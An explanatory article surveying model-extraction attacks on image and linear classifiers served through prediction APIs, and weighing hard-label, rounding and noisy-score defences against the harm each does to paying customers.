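# Hard labels and noisy scores as defences against model imitation through prediction APIs, and what each costs users

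## What a prediction API returns and how a copy is trained from it

A prediction API (application programming interface) lets customers send inputs to a machine-learning model over the internet and receive its answers, while the model itself stays on the provider's servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell this access, usually charging per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists health care and finance among the sectors that have adopted it. But someone who collects enough answers can use them as training examples for a copy of the model, without seeing the original's parameters or training data. Researchers call this kind of imitation "model extraction" or "model stealing".

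Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, carried out such attacks on Amazon's and BigML's services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. They attributed their best results to the amount of information in the responses. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities along with the predicted class. A provider can return less information or slightly inaccurate values, but either choice affects paying customers as well as imitators.

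### Logits, scores and labels

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as fox, dog and cat for animal photographs. For each photograph, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 1.79 for fox, 1.10 for dog and 0 for cat. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to each logit and dividing each result by their total. The three powers are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). These are the scores, which many papers call soft labels or confidence scores. The hard label is only the class with the highest score, here "fox". The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 0.69, and a small margin means the top two classes were nearly tied.

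Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the scores unchanged. Anyone who has the full scores can recover the logits up to a shared constant.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of detail an API can return: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, and the raw logits. They expect an imitator to do better with each increase in detail. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that probabilities produced a better copy than labels in every paper that compared the two.

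### Training the surrogate

An imitator can copy very simple models without training. A logistic regression computes its score as a fixed function of a weighted sum of the input features, so each returned score gives the imitator one equation in the unknown weights. Tramèr and colleagues needed only d + 1 random queries to solve for a whole model with d features. Such algebra rarely works on deep networks, so the imitator usually trains a second network, the surrogate, on the first one's answers.

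The imitator gathers unlabelled inputs, sends each to the API and stores it with the answer. The imitator then trains the surrogate on these pairs until its outputs match the API's. This method, called distillation, began as a way to save money on computing. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users.

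Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate is from its target. The standard choice is cross-entropy. Write p for the API's answer and q for the surrogate's current scores on the same input:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

For the fox photograph, full scores make this

−(0.60 ln q_fox + 0.30 ln q_dog + 0.10 ln q_cat).

An imitator who gets only the hard label writes it as (1, 0, 0), and two of the terms vanish:

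−ln q_fox.

Scores and hard labels change the surrogate differently at each training step. As Hinton and colleagues derive, the slope of the loss with respect to each of the surrogate's logits is q − p. Suppose the surrogate starts by giving every class a probability of one third. Trained on scores, it gets slopes of about −0.27 for fox, +0.03 for dog and +0.23 for cat. Training moves against the slope, so the fox logit rises, the cat logit falls, and the dog logit hardly moves. Trained on the hard label, it gets slopes of about −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33, so the dog and cat logits fall by the same amount. One scored answer shows that foxes look more like dogs than like cats, but a surrogate trained on hard labels has to learn this from many photographs, mostly those near the point where the original's prediction changes from one class to the other. Training on scores stops adjusting the surrogate's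 output for this photograph once it reaches (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), while training on the hard label keeps raising the fox probability towards 1.

Large classifiers are often so confident that the informative scores are very close to zero. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio carries a good deal of information about the shape of that 2, but such tiny numbers barely affect the loss. They therefore divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, in both models, during training. At T = 2 the fox photograph's scores flatten to roughly (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). An imitator can get the same result without the logits by raising each returned score to the power 1/T and rescaling the scores to sum to 1. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper, writes the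 imitator's loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tempered score lists. This differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that the surrogate cannot influence, so the training steps are identical.

Training a small network to match a larger one's scores can greatly improve its accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When they also trained the small network to match the large network's scores at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the material used for distillation. After a correction to a single bias term, the resulting network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned about 3s from the large network's scores on other digits. However, the researchers owned both networks and had the original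 training images, while someone imitating a model through an API usually does not own the model or have its training data.

### What the copy is for, and how to grade it

Jagielski and colleagues sort imitators by motive into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working classifier without paying to develop one or paying for each query. Google's minimum price in 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, which adds up for a customer with heavy traffic. In reconnaissance, the imitator uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. A spammer, for example, can study a copy of a spam filter to find messages it fails to catch, then try those on the original. A copy can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the original's training data.

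The two motives call for different measures of the surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the original give the same label, whether or not it is right. If the original classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and the surrogate also gets 90 right but errs on ten different photographs, the surrogate's accuracy is 90% but its fidelity is only 80%. That would satisfy the thief, but it might not satisfy the spammer, who needs a surrogate that repeats the original's mistakes.

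Accuracy and fidelity tend to be close in experiments. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries and plain training to copy a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The copy reached 86.5% accuracy and 87.4% fidelity. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber offer a possible explanation. Their copies reproduced the original's correct answers much better than its errors, so a more accurate original is also easier to match.

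Very high fidelity is harder to reach by training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the original model's answers, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Fidelity to the original averaged about 93.4% on test images and about 60% on random noise. They conclude that even an imitator with the exact training set could not do better. This limit probably reflects the dataset more than imitation in general, since the same paper reports 97.6% fidelity on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

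### The threat model

A security claim depends on what the opponent is assumed to be able to do. In most of this literature, the opponent has only query access through an ordinary account. They can submit any inputs and see the answers, but cannot read the model's parameters or measure the provider's hardware. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the defender typically does not know the attack method, the surrogate's architecture, or whether a given query comes from a customer or an imitator.

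Queries cost money and attract attention, so the imitator can send only a limited number. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used 1,000 to 45,000 queries, while attacks that rely on artificial inputs have usually needed millions. The quality of the copy also depends on how it is trained. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues' plainly trained surrogate reached 53.4% accuracy. MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also learns from images the imitator never sent to the API, reached 88.0% with the same 250 queries. Their imitator had the original training images without labels, which is a generous assumption. Still, a defence tested only against plain training may look stronger than it is.

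The choice of inputs matters for a similar reason. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, separate four sources: the original training data, other data from the same problem, unrelated data of the same type, and artificial data. For the animal classifier, these would be the provider's own photographs, other animal photographs, pictures of furniture, and computer-generated images. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, distinguish only two kinds of imitator, "distribution-aware" if their queries resemble the training data and "knowledge-limited" if they do not. Knowledge-limited imitators can still have some success. In the attack that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines, the imitator does not know what the API is for, queries it with images from the public ImageNet collection, and builds on a freely available pre-trained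 network. But some defences act more strongly on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so results against knowledge-limited imitators may not carry over to distribution-aware ones.

An informed imitator, which most papers call an adaptive attacker, knows which defence is running and adjusts to it. *QUEEN* (2024) describes one that receives an altered score list and applies a recovery function to estimate the clean list before training. An informed imitator can also send the same photograph many times and average out the noise. Researchers publish their defences, often with code, so it is optimistic to assume that an imitator is uninformed.

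### Measuring what users lose

Papers on defences mostly report two costs. One is the accuracy of the returned label, measured on test inputs with known answers. The other is distortion, the sum of the absolute changes to the scores:

Σₖ |altered scoreₖ − true scoreₖ|

It runs from 0, when the scores are unchanged, to 2, when all the probability has moved to classes that had none. Tramèr and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half of this, so their figures must be doubled to compare them with those here. Four possible answers for the fox photograph illustrate the two measures.

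| Answer | Label the customer reads | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| True scores (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | fox | 0 |
| Hard label, read as (1, 0, 0) | fox | 0.8 |
| Altered scores (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) | fox | 0.6 |
| Altered scores (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | dog | 0.4 |

Reading the hard label as the scores (1, 0, 0) raises the top score from 0.60 to 1 and lowers the other scores, which add up to 0.40, to 0. The distortion is therefore 2(1 − top score), or 0.8. For an input with a top score of 0.99, it would be 0.02. By this measure, withholding scores distorts the output very little on easy inputs and a lot on doubtful ones. This reading is a convention, since a customer who receives "fox" has not been told that its score is 1, but it puts labels and noisy scores on one scale.

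Distortion is a crude measure of harm. The answer (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) keeps the right label and has a lower distortion than the hard label, but it swaps second and third place, so a customer who wants the runner-up gets "cat" instead of "dog". The last row has the smallest distortion of the altered answers and is the only one that changes the label. The gap between the top two scores is 0.30, so moving slightly more than 0.15 from fox to dog changes the label, with a distortion just above 0.30.

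Label accuracy ignores everything below the top-ranked class. Wang and colleagues point out that it can also improve by luck, because noise sometimes changes a wrong prediction to the right class. *Model Privacy* (2025) defines harm to a user more generally as the average, over that user's queries, of whatever loss reflects their interest in the answer. Counting changed labels and measuring distortion are both versions of this definition. The same work proposes comparing defences only at equal harm to users, which is sensible, though the result depends on which user is considered.

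### Three things a provider can release

A provider can return full scores, a hard label, or altered scores. Scores can be altered with label-preserving noise, which never changes which class comes first, or with label-changing noise, which can. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) makes the same distinction between "accuracy-preserving" defences and "accuracy-constrained" ones, which can add more noise because they allow some correct labels to be lost, up to a set limit.

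Full scores withhold nothing from the customer or the imitator. A hard label hides from the imitator that the fox looks more like a dog than a cat, but it also hides from the customer that the model gave "fox" a score of only 60%. Adding noise is an attempt to limit what the imitator learns without the same loss to the customer. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) describes an ideal defence as one that stays useful to customers while giving an imitator no measurable benefit beyond the final label. For that to work, the altered scores must keep something that a customer can use and an informed imitator cannot, even though both receive the same numbers.

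## Returning only the label

Withholding the scores is the simplest defence. The provider drops the probabilities from each response but doesn't change the model, so the labels stay as accurate as before. How much this slows an imitator depends on the kind of model. For the simplest kind, a little algebra shows the effect.

### One score, one equation

For a logistic regression with two classes, write w·x for the weighted sum of the d input features and β for the constant added to it. The score for the first class is

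score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Anyone who receives the score can undo this formula. Dividing the score by one minus the score and taking the natural logarithm gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = w·x + β.

The imitator chose x and has the score, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β. The equation is linear in these unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation can be derived from the others. Random inputs almost always meet that condition.

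Take a spam filter that has two features with weights of 2 and −1, and a β of 0.5. The imitator knows none of these values and sends three queries.

| Query | Score for spam | ln(score / (1 − score)) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | spam |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | spam |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | not spam |

The first query gives β = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the second and third results gives the weights, 2 and −1, so the imitator has the whole filter.

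With labels alone, the same three queries give only inequalities: β is positive, the first weight plus β is positive, and the second weight plus β is negative. Infinitely many filters satisfy these. More queries would narrow the choice but never settle it, because doubling both weights and β leaves every label unchanged. A thief can learn from labels where the boundary between spam and other mail lies, which is enough to sort email, but not how quickly the score rises as an email moves away from that boundary.

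### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues first ran the equation-solving attack on two-class models they had trained locally. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's minimum price, such an attack would have cost less than $0.10.

The method also works on models with more classes, although the equations are no longer linear and the imitator has to solve them numerically. Each query returns several scores, so it gives several equations. For a five-class model with 530 unknown parameters, the imitator needed only 265 queries to reach 99.96% agreement on test data, and 530 queries for a perfect match.

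Amazon's service used logistic regression and charged $0.0001 per prediction. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and $0.07. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and $0.15. The second copy needed more queries because Amazon sorted numerical features into bins before applying the weights, so the researchers first had to find the bins' edges. The service also accepted queries with missing features and treated them as zeros, which made it easy to isolate one weight at a time. Both copies matched the originals on all tested inputs.

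BigML let model owners charge other users for predictions only if the model was a decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input and ends at a "leaf", which holds a label and a confidence value. It has no weights to solve for, but the confidence values often differed between leaves, so the researchers could use them to tell leaves apart. They changed one feature at a time and looked for a change in the response, which meant the input had reached a different leaf. They then found the exact threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between the two feature values.

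The test tree, trained on German credit records, had 26 leaves, and only two had the same label and confidence value. The attack recovered every path through the tree with 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when it used incomplete inputs. Whatever fee per query the tree's owner set, a customer who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions would have saved money by copying the tree.

Returning only labels removes these fingerprints, since many leaves share a label. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues later did, in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019), and reported comparable efficiency.

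### Finding the boundary from labels

An imitator can recover the equations with an older attack by Lowd and Meek. The imitator starts with two inputs that have different labels, such as a spam email and an ordinary one, then queries the point halfway between them and keeps whichever half still has different labels at its ends. Ten steps shrink the interval about a thousandfold. The search ends very close to the boundary, where w·x + β = 0, which is again a linear equation. Enough of these points determine the boundary, but finding each one takes a series of queries instead of one.

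On two-class linear models, Tramèr and colleagues found that the Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as equation-solving. Their alternative, adaptive retraining, needed fewer queries than Lowd–Meek but produced a slightly less exact copy. The imitator trains a surrogate on some random queries, picks new inputs for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain, sends those to the API and trains again. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Adaptive retraining worked about as well when the service encoded the features itself, whereas the Lowd–Meek attack fails in that case.

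The table compares average results with and without scores. The costs apply Amazon's 2016 price to every attack.

| Original model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear | 41 queries, 100% agreement, under $0.01 | 827 queries, over 99%, $0.08 |
| Multiclass softmax regression | 260 queries, 100%, $0.03 | 26,000 queries, over 99.9%, $2.60 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | 5,410 queries, over 99.9%, $0.54 | 108,200 queries, 99.2%, $10.82 |

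Returning only labels made the attacks 20 to 100 times more expensive, but even the largest softmax model took only 65,000 queries, or $6.50. A factor of 100 protects a model much more if the attack is already expensive, or if the provider notices and blocks accounts that send tens of thousands of odd queries.

The neural networks were the hardest to imitate. Choosing queries near the boundary hardly helped, and the researchers doubted that an imitator with a larger budget would still save money over paying for predictions honestly. However, the networks were tiny, and the inputs were mostly random points rather than realistic examples. Later attacks on much larger networks do better because they use realistic images and pre-trained surrogates.

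### Rounding the scores

A provider could also keep the scores but round them. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated the equation-solving attack on softmax models with rounded scores, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than adaptive retraining with only labels.

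The spam filter shows why. Rounded to two decimals, its three scores become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Solving the equations with these scores gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a β of 0.49. All three values shrink slightly towards zero, but by nearly the same proportion, so the boundary hardly moves. Rounding does more damage when the score is close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.999 becomes 1.00, which makes the logarithm infinite. An imitator can avoid this by choosing inputs with less extreme scores.

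Rounding the scores affected decision trees differently, because it can make two leaves indistinguishable to the attacker. For most of the classification trees tested, even rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. For two trees, rounding did not help until the scores had only two decimals. Trees that predict a number rather than a class gained no protection, because the number itself identified the leaf.

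Rounding scores is therefore a poor substitute for withholding them when the model is a softmax regression, but it can work well for a classification tree. The experiment did not include deep networks. Imitators of deep networks do not solve for exact parameters, so they need precise scores even less.

### Copying deep networks from labels

Imitators of deep networks usually train a surrogate even when the API returns scores, so removing the scores changes the quality of their training data but not their method.

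In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tested how well an imitator can copy a classifier from labels alone. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made 180 copies of each, varying the surrogate's architecture, the number of queries and the images. The imitators used CIFAR-10 training images, images from CINIC-10 (a harder collection with the same ten classes), or artificial pictures of those classes from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives the fidelity of surrogates using ResNet-18, a standard image network, to an original using ResNet-34, another standard network with about 21 million parameters. The original classified 93.6% of test images correctly.

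| Images sent to the API | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Artificial images | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

A larger surrogate trained on 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images reached 96.7% accuracy, three points better than the original. It did better because it started from weights already trained on ImageNet, while the original started from scratch. But an imitator who holds most of the provider's training images already has much of what the provider paid for, so the CINIC-10 results are a fairer test of theft. Even there, an outsider with 45,000 suitable photographs and no scores got a copy that agreed with the original nine times out of ten.

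The artificial images produced weaker copies, and an imitator without real photographs would have badly overestimated them, because the surrogates scored above 93% on held-out artificial images. With active learning, which again favours inputs the surrogate is unsure about, 10,000 artificial images gave 78.6% fidelity, a higher figure than 45,000 had given without it. The paper calls this a "data-free" attack, though Stable Diffusion and the surrogate's starting weights had both come from training on real photographs. A smaller surrogate network trained from scratch on 45,000 artificial images reached only 68.3% fidelity to the same original.

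These copies may be less useful for reconnaissance than their fidelity suggests. The researchers used some of the surrogates to craft adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to cause a mistake, and tested these on the original models. Success rates ranged from 0 to 16%. The researchers suspect that their method made changes too small to carry over, so an attack that makes larger changes might succeed more often.

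Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, gave their imitator far less to start with. In one version it had only 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds, and no photographs. A generator network learned to turn random numbers into images resembling these pictures. The imitator sent the generated images to the original model, trained the surrogate on the returned labels, used the surrogate to improve the generator, and repeated the cycle.

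To improve the generator's images, the attacker needs to know how small changes to an image would change the original model's output. Earlier attacks estimated this from small changes in the scores, which took many extra queries. When the API returns only a label, a small change to an image usually leaves the output the same. Sanyal and colleagues therefore measured the changes on the surrogate, which becomes more like the original as training goes on. They also penalised the generator for producing too many images of the same class. Without this penalty, some classes almost disappeared from the training data, and accuracy fell by about six points.

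After 8 million queries, the copy reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.6% for the original. An earlier label-only method used about 4 billion queries to copy a slightly weaker classifier and reached only 50.2%. Having no suitable images still makes imitation much more expensive, since 8 million queries would have cost $800 at Amazon's old price, compared with $4.50 for 45,000.

### Can a provider alter a few labels?

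A provider that returns only labels can still deliberately make some of them wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. One slightly alters the input before classifying it, and the other returns the most common label in a small region around the input. Because every wrong label harms a customer, they set both defences to change only about 1% of the answers. In most cases, the surrogate model's performance fell by no more than one percentage point.

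This is roughly what one would expect, since 1% of 45,000 training examples is 450 wrong labels, and neural networks tolerate that much error in ordinary datasets. The researchers conclude that no current preventive defence can protect an image classifier from label-only imitation. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that two defences failed at a rate of wrong labels that customers would barely notice. It does not show what happens when a provider accepts more wrong labels or concentrates them on suspicious queries.

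### When the missing scores matter most

The advantage of scores varies widely between experiments. The results below are all for copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the first three from earlier papers.

| Attack | Images sent | Measure | With scores | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 100,000 unrelated photographs | accuracy | 88.2% | 53.6% |
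| Active-learning attack | 10,000 unrelated photographs | fidelity | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Model-inversion attack | 10,000 unrelated photographs, made more relevant | fidelity | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | generated, starting from drawn shapes | accuracy | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | generated, starting from photographs of 10 other classes | accuracy | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | generated, starting from photographs of 40 other classes | accuracy | 94.0% | 92.1% |

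How much an attack loses without the scores seems to depend mostly on the images it uses. In the first row, Knockoff Nets, the ImageNet-based attack from the previous section, lost almost 35 points. The model-inversion attack in the third row, which first uses the original model to make its images more relevant, lost only 2.4 points. Sanyal and colleagues' results also suggest this, with the smallest gap for the most varied set of real photographs. Their comparison slightly favours the score-based attack, because they allowed it 20 million queries and the label-only attack 8 million. In a separate test, however, the label-only copy had stopped improving by 8 million queries.

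A likely reason is that a hard label leaves out little information when the classifier is confident and much more when it is unsure. For example, a drawing of a red triangle belongs to none of the classes, so the classifier may split its probability among several of them. The label then shows only which class scored highest, while the scores also show how close the others were.

Relevant images can help an attacker more than scores do. Sanyal and colleagues list results for attacks on a weaker CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy. Knockoff Nets, using scores and photographs from 40 unrelated classes, produced a copy with 65.7% accuracy. Their own label-only attack started from the same 40 classes but generated better images, and its copy reached 76.0%.

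An imitator can also make up for missing scores by sending more queries. In the active-learning attack above, 10,000 queries with scores gave 77.3% fidelity, and it took roughly three times as many, 30,000, to reach a similar 78.4% with labels alone. Attacks using CIFAR-10's own images show the same trend, but only when results from different papers are compared. At 1,000 queries, Oliynyk and colleagues' best label-only copy was about six points less accurate than one that Jagielski and colleagues had made with scores. At 4,000 to 5,000 queries, the gap was three points. Jagielski and colleagues also used a better training method and a more accurate original, so the scores probably account for only part of the gap. Another score-based attack in the same collection did slightly worse than the label-only copies at both query counts.

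The number of classes should matter too. A label carries at most one bit of information with two classes, about 3.3 bits with ten and 6.6 bits with a hundred. The score list grows much faster, because every additional class adds another number. This fits the 2016 results, where removing the scores multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 for two-class linear models and by 100 for multiclass ones, although the multiclass copies also matched their originals more closely.

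When there are many classes, an imitator that receives only labels must find inputs that the original assigns to each one. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using 10 million queries and an original that was 78.5% accurate. Their copy reached 72.8% accuracy starting from CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 43.6% starting from drawn shapes. CIFAR-100 is harder for any classifier, so the missing scores do not explain the whole drop. But an imitator without relevant images is clearly much worse off when it has a hundred classes to cover.

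A provider therefore cannot easily predict how much protection it will get from returning only labels. A company whose classifier handles ordinary photographs should assume that imitators can find suitable images. Returning only labels may better protect a classifier for rare medical scans, because few outsiders have such scans.

### Is imitation inevitable?

Any labels that are useful to customers may also be enough to train a copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue this formally, starting from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. In one version, the program can make up any input, as an imitator can with an API. So if an algorithm can learn a type of model to within some error using q labels, an imitator can run the same algorithm against the API and get a copy within the same error using q queries.

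For linear classifiers, q is small. One such algorithm copied a classifier with 64 features without scores, using 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price. The copy was nearly exact. With the vectors that give the two boundaries' directions scaled to length 1, the copy's differed from the original's by at most 0.0001. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so each further decimal place takes about the same number of additional queries.

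The argument also covers some noisy labels. Suppose a two-class API returns the wrong label with probability ρ, which is always below one half. An imitator can send the same input repeatedly and take the majority answer. To learn the model this way, it is enough to send

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is the chance of failure that the original algorithm allowed (the noisy version allows twice that). With q = 900 and δ = 0.01, a ρ of 0.1 gives about 128,000 queries, or $13. A ρ of 0.4 gives about 2 million, or $205. These are upper limits, and a more efficient algorithm did far better in practice. With 40% of the labels wrong, it copied the 64-feature classifier using 36,546 queries, for $3.65. The provider would have ruined the service for its customers and raised the price of a copy by less than four dollars.

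Majority voting assumes that the API draws fresh noise each time. If the provider stored its first answer and repeated it, the imitator would learn nothing from repeating a query and would need a method that works even when some inputs have wrong labels. The proof also fails if some inputs get the wrong label at least half the time, because the majority is then likely to be wrong too.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that exploits this gap. It answers each query with a new linear classifier, drawn at random from a set of accurate ones. These classifiers mostly agree on easy inputs and disagree near the boundary, where active learners send their queries. The best active-learning algorithms failed to recover the model, but a simple algorithm that learned from a fixed batch of inputs, without seeking out the boundary, succeeded. The researchers take this as a sign that a provider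 might have to give up accuracy to prevent imitation.

Sanyal and colleagues go further and cite this work as showing that "model extraction is inevitable". This is true in the sense that some finite number of queries will produce a good copy if the imitator knows what type of model the provider uses and an algorithm can learn that type from labels. But the theorem does not guarantee that the number is small. For linear classifiers, researchers can calculate the number, and the queries cost a few cents. For deep networks, the theorem gives no comparable figure, and the experiments range from thousands of queries to millions, depending mainly on the images.

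Whether copying a model is worthwhile depends on what the imitator would otherwise have to pay. A customer has no reason to make 827 queries to copy a model if they need only 500 predictions, but does if they need a million. Someone building a competing classifier would compare the API's price with the cost of having people label the same images. At 2016 prices, 45,000 labels cost from $4.50 at Amazon to $22.50 at Google, and few human annotators would work for that. Removing the scores can multiply the number of queries needed several times, but while labels remain this cheap, an imitator with suitable images can buy more of them.

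Label-only attacks also mean that label-preserving noise can protect a model no better than a label-only API would. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, the noise does nothing against an imitator who discards the scores and keeps the label.

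## Noise that leaves the predicted label unchanged

Label-preserving noise cannot stop an imitator from using the labels, but it may still suit a provider whose customers want scores. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues at IBM aimed to make the returned scores so misleading that an imitator would do better to ignore them and pay for more queries. The best-known methods date from 2018 to 2024 and have been tested mostly on small image collections.

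### The provider's problem

Write p for the true scores and r for the scores the API returns. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, set out the task as a constrained optimisation. For each query, the provider chooses r to

maximise the harm to the surrogate's training

subject to

rₖ ≥ 0 for every class k, and Σₖ rₖ = 1

Σₖ |rₖ − pₖ| ≤ ε

top class of r = top class of p.

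The noisy scores must still be a valid list of probabilities, their distortion must stay within a limit ε that the provider sets, and the label must not change. When ε is smaller than the gap between the top two scores, the distortion limit is enough to keep the label from changing. The provider can add far more noise to confident predictions without changing the label. If a ten-class model gives one class a score of nearly 1, the provider can flatten all ten scores to about 0.1, a distortion of 1.8, and still keep the right class narrowly ahead.

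The harm is hard to calculate because it depends on the surrogate, which the provider never sees. Each method therefore relies on a guess about how the surrogate is trained.

### The reverse sigmoid

Lee and colleagues' method changes each score with a fixed formula:

uₖ = pₖ − β × [s(γ × ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ))) − 1/2]

rₖ = uₖ / Σⱼ uⱼ

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), and β sets the amount of noise while γ sets its shape. The bracket is positive for scores above one half and negative for scores below it, so the formula lowers high scores and raises low ones. To derive it, the researchers assumed that the surrogate already matched the original and was trained with cross-entropy, then looked for noise that would raise its loss.

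With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the fox photograph's scores of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) become (0.513, 0.303, 0.184), a distortion of 0.17. A photograph that the model is almost sure about, with scores of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), becomes (0.546, 0.227, 0.227), a distortion of 0.90. The noise distorts the confident prediction much more, and a customer can hardly tell the two photographs apart from their scores.

An imitator who knows the formula cannot simply invert it, because different true scores can give the same uₖ. As the true score rises from 0, uₖ falls, then rises, then falls again near 1. At these settings, true scores of 0.10 and 0.018 both give a uₖ of 0.208. If each uₖ could come from two true scores, a list of K values could come from up to 2^K lists of true scores, or 1,024 for ten classes.

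The same curve can change the label, although the researchers wanted to avoid this. A class with a true score of one in a million gets a uₖ of 0.44, while a class with a true score of 0.40 gets only 0.42. If 0.40 was the highest score, the one-in-a-million class now comes first. If β is at most 1, this can happen only when the top score is one half or lower, so only uncertain inputs are at risk. Lee and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 their protected API gave the same label as the unprotected model on only 85% of test images, although its accuracy fell just two points, from 75% to 73%.

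The imitator had some of the original training images, without labels, and sent 19,200 queries. Agreement between the surrogate and the original fell from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 84% to 60% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. On MNIST, the surrogate reached 68% accuracy, compared with 99% for the original. The method needs only a few arithmetic operations per score, so it adds very little computation. However, it distorts the scores heavily. On MNIST, the average change per class was 0.17, which over ten classes adds up to 1.7 out of a possible 2.

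### Prediction poisoning

An imitator trains a model on the scores, which an honest customer only reads. Orekondy and colleagues designed their noise to interfere with that training while changing the scores as little as possible.

At each training step, the imitator adjusts all of the surrogate's weights slightly. Let gₖ be the direction of adjustment that most quickly raises the logarithm of the surrogate's score for class k. With true scores, the step for one input is b = Σₖ pₖgₖ. With altered scores, it is a = Σₖ rₖgₖ. Prediction poisoning looks for the r that makes the angle between these two steps as large as possible:

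maximise ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖²

At 0° the surrogate moves in the same direction as before. Beyond 90°, a small step makes it a worse match for the true scores on that input. Finding the best r exactly is hard, so the method approximates it. For each class, it considers the scores the model would give if it were certain of that class. It picks the set of scores whose step differs most from the true one and mixes it into the true scores until the distortion reaches ε.

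The fox photograph is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the surrogate's only adjustable weights are its three logits, and it starts by giving every class one third. The true scores then move the fox, dog and cat logits by amounts proportional to (+0.27, −0.03, −0.23). A certain "fox" would produce a step 23° away from this, a certain "dog" 97° and a certain "cat" 143°, so the method picks cat. The distance from the true scores to (0, 0, 1) is 1.8. For a distortion of 0.4, the share of "cat" in the mixture is 0.4 / 1.8, or 0.22, and the API returns

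0.78 × (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) + 0.22 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.47, 0.23, 0.30).

The surrogate's step is now (+0.13, −0.10, −0.03). It points about 40° away from the true step and moves only 37% as far in the true direction. The label is still "fox", but it would change to "cat" if the provider allowed a distortion above 0.6.

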